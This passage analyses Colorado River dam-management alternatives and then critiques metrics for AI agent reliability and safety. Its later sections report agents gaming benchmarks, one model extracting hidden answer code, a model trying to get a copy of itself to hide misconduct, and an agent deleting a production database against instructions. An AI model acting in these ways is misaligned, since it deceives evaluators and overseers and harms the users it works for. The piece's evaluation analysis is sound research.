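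It was right to keep the alternatives that need new agreements or powers. Removing them would have left only No Action and Basic Coordination, and Basic Coordination keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in only a fifth of critically dry months. Readers would then not have seen how much the states could gain by agreeing.

The legal obstacles are a matter of degree because people can remove them, with varying effort. Suppose that a cut of 2.1 maf, the most under Supply Driven, requires an agreement, and that without one the cut is No Action's 0.6 maf. Basic Coordination can order 1.48 maf with no agreement. If $p$ is the probability of an agreement, the first option saves more water on average when

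$$2.1\,p + 0.6\,(1-p) > 1.48, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.59.$$

A cautious manager would want a higher probability, since a failed agreement could do severe damage. The manager can also plan for failure. For example, the rules for 2027 and 2028 keep the total cut at 1.25 maf whether or not the states agree on how to divide it.

Physical limits seem better suited to a filter, but they usually rule out an action in a particular situation rather than a whole policy. A release of 8.23 maf is possible when Lake Powell is high but may be impossible when it is below 3,490 feet. Such a limit belongs in the simulation, which can show how often each policy runs into it. Even the dams can be modified, given enough time and money. Advocates of draining Lake Powell propose new tunnels near the riverbed, which would make the 3,490-foot limit irrelevant for water deliveries.

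A filter should therefore exclude only what nobody could do within the planning period at any acceptable cost. Whether a policy passes can change over time. Existing wildlife approvals cover reductions of up to 3.0 maf in flows below Lake Mead until January 2028, and the agencies are still working on an extension. The same cut could be lawful in 2027 but need further approval in 2029.

### Dry futures, shallow cuts and missing effects

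The futures include a critically dry group, with flows 15% to 42% below the driest decade on record, which largely addresses the possible criticism that the futures are too wet. But a reader who looked only at the Bureau's group for recent conditions would get too hopeful a picture. That group covers average flows of 12 to 13 maf. The average was 12.8 maf for 2014 to 2023 but 12.1 maf for 2016 to 2025, at the bottom of the range, and the later period doesn't include 2026, which had the lowest snowpack on record.

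The criticism that the cuts are too shallow is harder to answer. Environmental groups told FOX 13 News that neither the states nor the federal government is acknowledging how much less water there is. A rough water balance for Lake Mead supports them. In 2027 the Lower Basin states may use 6.25 maf, Mexico would receive 1.25 maf with the reduction assumed in the model, and evaporation and other losses take about 1.3 maf. The total is 8.8 maf, but Lake Powell would release only 6 to 7 maf in a dry year. Tributaries and extra conservation fill only part of the gap, so Lake Mead would continue to fall. The Department answers that the framework allows cuts of up to 3.0 maf, but the first rules use less than half of that.

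The states object to the plan for opposite reasons. Nevada is suing the federal government over it. Shawcroft argues that Utah can't cut further because its users already run short of water whenever the mountains get too little snow. By early October, the Lower Basin states had not agreed on how to share their cuts, and Shawcroft said that the seven states' commissioners had not negotiated for months.

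Other critics think the government compared the wrong things. HPPR's *Antiquated dams are compounding the Colorado River crisis* (2026) describes a report in which six experts argue that the dams no longer suit a smaller river and that managers now hold back water to protect the dams. They want an independent study of changes to the system, possibly including draining Lake Powell. All six alternatives keep Lake Powell in use. A plan to drain it would score zero on the months above 3,500 feet, however much water it delivered, because that measure is based on keeping the present dam.

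The summary comparison has five measures: the levels of the two lakes, forced cuts near dead pool, average ordered cuts and average releases from Glen Canyon Dam. Beaches and fish appear only in the more detailed analyses. In 2026 the Bureau cancelled a controlled flood for the beaches and a cool-water release for the fish because Lake Powell was so low. The Endangered Species Act sets a minimum standard for protecting the humpback chub instead of weighing the fish against other criteria. The US Fish and Wildlife Service found that the preferred alternative is likely to harm the chub but not to jeopardise its survival, so the plan could go ahead with conservation measures.

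The Department of the Interior says it responded to thousands of comments on the draft by updating the modelling assumptions and adding analysis of environmental, social and economic effects. It also concedes that the expiring rules were not robust enough. It relies mainly on shorter-term rules that it can revise as conditions change, and does not promise larger cuts or a different dam.

### Choosing without stated weights

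The Bureau of Reclamation justifies its choice by saying that the preferred alternative "appropriately balances" the trade-offs. It gives no weights for the criteria and no probabilities for the four groups of futures.

This avoids a dispute over weights, which could have delayed rules that had to be ready by 1 October. The states were unlikely to agree on how many months of safety at Lake Powell are worth a given cut in Arizona. The results also stay in natural units, so a city can look at the cuts, a power company can look at the lake levels, and each can decide how likely a very dry decade is. Parties with different priorities may accept the same policy for different reasons.

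The disadvantage is that nobody can check the balance. Take only the two lake levels in the critically dry group. Maximum Operational Flexibility beats the preferred alternative by 25 percentage points at Lake Powell and loses by 7 at Lake Mead. In a weighted sum, the preferred alternative wins only if

$$7\,w_{\text{Mead}} > 25\,(1-w_{\text{Mead}}), \quad \text{that is, if } w_{\text{Mead}} > 0.78.$$

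Few people would give Lake Mead more than three and a half times the weight of Lake Powell, especially in a plan whose most urgent aim is to protect Glen Canyon Dam. The case for the preferred alternative must therefore depend largely on other results, such as its smaller average cuts in moderately dry futures compared with the most protective alternatives. Those results may be a good reason to prefer it, but readers can't tell how much safety the Bureau was willing to give up for them.

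The problem will return every two years because each new set of rules can strike a different balance within the same wide limits. Without stated weights or minimum standards, the states will find it hard to tell whether new rules reflect a change in the river or in the government's priorities.

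## Scoring complete runs of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, which it uses over many steps to complete a task. Developers call the connecting software a scaffold or harness, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent. That combination is the policy, and one attempt at a task is a trajectory, usually called a run. A tester can have an agent attempt the same task as many times as they like.

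Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. An airline's agent that completes 80% of requests might fail on the same 20% every time, or on a random 20%. In the first case the airline can send those requests to its staff, but in the second it can't predict which requests will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that go beyond the success rate, and applies them to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

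### Two benchmarks and twelve measures

The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes a database. It succeeds if the final database is correct. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

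Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. For further runs, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user. They also changed formats such as dates and field names, and made some tool calls fail. After each run, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

| Group | Measure | What a high score means |
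|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | runs take them in the same order |
| | Resources | cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Predictability | Calibration | stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
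| | Brier score | confidence is close to the actual result |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | accuracy holds up when formats change |
| | Prompts | accuracy holds up when the wording changes |
| Safety | Compliance | few runs break a rule |
| | Harm | violations are mild |

All the measures run from 0 to 1.

### Consistency by hand

If a share $\hat p_t$ of the runs of task $t$ succeed, outcome consistency is the average over all $T$ tasks of

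$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

Four successes in five runs give $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.04. Five successes or five failures give 1. The formula in the preprint gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score over only five runs is 0.2 because the runs sometimes agree by luck.

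Suppose one run searches, opens a page, calculates and answers, while another searches, calculates, opens a page and answers. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four positions, so the order scores 0.5. *Methodology*, the Princeton University research group's guide to the measures, specifies that both comparisons use only successful runs.

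Resource consistency is $e^{-CV}$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If five runs cost $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6, the mean and the standard deviation are both $2, so $CV$ is 1 and the score is 0.37.

An agent that always fails a task gets the same outcome consistency score on it as an agent that always solves it. Suppose agent X solves 40 of 100 tasks in every run and never solves the rest. Agent Y solves 80 tasks in every run, including X's 40, and solves each of the other 20 in four runs out of five. X scores 1 and Y scores 0.87, although Y does at least as well on every task. The share of tasks solved in all five runs, 40% for X and 80% for Y, is a better guide for someone who wants consistent success.

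### Confidence by hand

With $c_i$ for the stated confidence in run $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Brier score in this version is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose two agents each complete seven of ten tasks. One states 70% confidence on every task, while the other states 95% on the tasks it completes and 30% on the tasks it fails.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
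|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% or 30% | 0.88 | **1.00** | **0.97** |

Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate among runs with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counted as half. The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help in deciding which results to check.

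The Brier score also rises with accuracy alone. An agent that always states its success rate $a$ as its confidence scores $1 - a(1-a)$, which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even if it can't tell which tasks it will complete. The three most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* complete 79% to 80% of tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored 0.83 or 0.84 by stating 80% every time.

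### How hard the disturbances were

Each robustness measure divides accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewordings lower one agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, its score is 0.85. An agent that drops from 20% to 17% gets the same score, although the first agent loses four times as many tasks.

Most agents scored close to 1 on faults, but the test may have been too easy. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of cases, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. In a run with ten calls, the agent would have an 81% chance of encountering no errors. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the high scores are weak evidence of how well agents recover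 from errors.

Rabanser and colleagues describe no check that a rewording keeps the task's meaning and difficulty. In one of their examples, the original question is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Because they generated the rewordings once for each benchmark, comparisons between agents are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

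### A safety score of 0.99

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for violations, such as a wrong refund or a failure to verify the customer's identity. The worst violation in a run receives a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

Suppose an agent commits a violation of the highest severity, such as deleting a company's database, in 1% of its runs. It scores $1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99$. An agent that commits a minor violation, with severity 0.25, in 4% of its runs gets the same score, because $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$.

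Converting ratings into severities makes violations look milder. GPT-4o rates each problem from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example. The formula treats these ratings as medium, with a severity of 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues report that most violations are low to moderate, but on the tracker ten of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or less. Those agents' average violation is therefore at least medium, a category that includes exposing personal data.

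Severe failures may also be too rare to appear in the test. The 26 τ-bench tasks give 130 ordinary runs per agent. If none contains a severe violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, even if the runs are independent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. But an agent that does this once in 200 runs on average has only a 48% chance of doing it at least once in 130 runs.

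### What the 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended searches allow more kinds of failure.

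The comparison between reliability and accuracy depends partly on their scales. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest agent scores 0.69 on reliability, because it fails consistently and disturbances barely reduce its low accuracy. Reliability therefore has less room to rise than accuracy. But this can't explain why the newest models made no progress on GAIA, since their scores were still well short of 1.

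Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation is the formula, which gives full marks for consistency to a small model that fails every hard task five times. On the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55. Comparing models only on tasks that both solve at least once would help separate the two explanations.

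The individual groups showed different patterns:

- Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and their use of computing resources was hard to predict, especially on GAIA.
- Rewordings affected some models much more than others, and newer models were modestly better at handling them.
- Calibration improved, most clearly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but for most models confidence there still barely separated successes from failures. On GAIA it stagnated or got worse.
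- The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

### Equal weights, with safety outside

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The Brier score alone represents predictability, so it has a weight of one third. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of consistency, so its weight is one ninth. As at Glen Canyon Dam, the weight each criterion gets under equal weighting depends on how the analyst groups the criteria. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other weights may suit other uses.

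The Brier score also varies most, and accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the first and last agents on the tracker. Because it rises with accuracy, the overall score does too. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.88, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so the measures are less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues claim.

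They leave safety out of the average because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. For example, if safety were a fourth part with equal weight, a catastrophe in 1% of runs would lower the overall score by 0.0025, and a 0.01 gain in consistency would offset it. Multiplying the other scores by the safety score, as driving benchmarks do with safety terms within a scene, would still lower the total by only 1%.

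But the same argument applies to the safety score, because it is also an average. Reporting 0.99 separately helps little if readers take it for an excellent result. A limit on only severe violations, such as at most one in 10,000 runs, would protect better against rare disasters. Showing with 95% confidence that the limit is met would take about 30,000 runs with no severe violations.

Rabanser and colleagues want to treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Taken literally, this rule would reject many new agents by chance, because one more violation in 130 runs lowers the score. They also suggest that agents should meet minimum thresholds before a company deploys them, but they don't give numbers.

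*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight separate dimensions without default weights, and anyone who needs a single total must declare the weights before scoring. It gives an agent the lowest safety rating if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other results. This rule prevents good results elsewhere from hiding frequent violations, but an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs would not trigger it.

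### Reliable for whom

None of the twelve measures covers fairness, which Rabanser and colleagues place outside their scope. Raza and colleagues include it as a dimension and define it by differences in performance or harm between groups.

Two of the twelve measures, prompt robustness and outcome consistency, could show something about equity if testers broke them down. A prompt robustness of 0.90 may mean that every customer's chance of success falls by a tenth, or that it is halved for 20% of customers, perhaps those who write in a second language, and unchanged for the rest. Low outcome consistency is also a kind of unequal treatment, because if an agent approves the same refund in three runs out of five, two customers with identical claims can get different answers by luck.

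### Successes that break a rule

An agent can reach the correct final result in an unacceptable way. Suppose an airline's AI agent changes the right booking but skips the identity check. τ-bench records a success because the final database is correct. For the compliance measure, GPT-4o reads the whole run, so the violation is caught.

Agents can also submit an answer without doing the work. Kirgis (2025), one of the Princeton researchers, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the benchmark's dataset in a web search and took the answer from it. In another run, DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a paper's results but submitted a fixed value after a file failed to load. The Princeton team later found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory and through online copies. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the known copies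 before the final experiments.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

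METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
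|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on how cheating runs are counted. If three of ten runs on a hard task succeed honestly, three fail and four cheat, the success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate is far longer than any task in the test, so it is an extrapolation.

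For an employer who needs work done within the rules, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule. As an estimate of what the model is able to do, it may be too low, because a model can take a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Leaving the runs out would be harmless only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, which is doubtful. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the task. METR itself inferred from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve the post, though METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.)

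A low number of violations may also be misleading, because a compliance score of 1 means only that the judge found no violations. METR warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for safety from outside attacks, scoring each complete run separately for a safe outcome, awareness of the attack and usefulness. A safe outcome alone is not enough for the user, because the agent may have avoided harm without noticing the attack, or by refusing a legitimate task.

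### Counting steps and scoring runs

Some measures count events at individual steps, such as failed tool calls or forbidden actions. Others give one score to the complete run. Suppose an airline's agent may not refund more than $500 on a ticket without a supervisor's approval. If it pays a customer two $300 refunds for the same ticket, checking each payment separately would miss the violation, but checking the whole run would show that the refunds total $600.

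Rates per step also depend on how many steps an agent takes. One forbidden action gives a rate of 10% in a run of 10 steps, but 2% in a run of 50. An agent could lower its rate by adding harmless searches, without reducing the harm to the customer. The share of runs with a violation is the better measure for choosing between agents.

The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues counts only the worst violation in each run, so ten small violations score the same as one. Scoring each step would distinguish these cases and show engineers where the violations occur. A live monitor also has to score individual steps, because it must stop a wrong refund before the money leaves the account. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring both the process and the outcome, since a small early error can lead to serious actions later.

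Step-level patterns can also suggest improvements. In an analysis of 2,184 runs, Kirgis reports that agents were almost twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. This is a correlation, and easy tasks may be easier to check. If testers rewarded every check, agents could learn to perform pointless ones, much as the language model in the dosing task asked too many questions when it was rewarded for asking them.

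### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. With 26 τ-bench tasks, each one counts for nearly 4% of an agent's accuracy on that benchmark. They also acknowledge that an automated judge has its own reliability problems, and they plan to have people validate its verdicts. This validation is especially important when violations are rare. If 1% of runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, about two thirds of the runs it flags are clean.

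Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, so each score reflects both the model and the harness. *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark with a different harness, although corrections to the grading explain part of the gain. Rabanser and colleagues intend to test other harnesses, including Claude Code. They also switched off random word choice wherever the model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, kept their default settings.

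They accept that the choice and grouping of measures are subjective, and encourage others to propose alternatives. Users also don't always want a high score on every measure. For example, a brainstorming tool that always produces the same ideas would score well on consistency but be useless. They respond that users can drop or reweight measures to suit the purpose, which is reasonable but makes a single public ranking less meaningful.

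Another objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability. In the tracker, accuracy predicts much of the ranking, but two agents with nearly equal accuracy (27.6% and 27.9%) have predictability scores of 0.59 and 0.46.

Developers could also game the scores. An agent that immediately gives up on every task and reports zero confidence would have perfect outcome consistency, a perfect Brier score and no violations. Its robustness would be undefined, since its normal accuracy is zero. The scores therefore have to appear next to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues warn of gaming and insist that high scores are at most a necessary condition for deployment, alongside human oversight and monitoring.

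### Newer models

AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* reported modest gains for the 14 models in the researchers' preprint. The preprint's final version added newer models, corrected the consistency formula and blocked agents' access to GAIA's answers, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

The tracker has no results for models released after Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and they have paused adding new models to the HAL leaderboard. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimates a time horizon but doesn't report the twelve measures. It is therefore unknown whether reliability still lags behind accuracy in the newest models.
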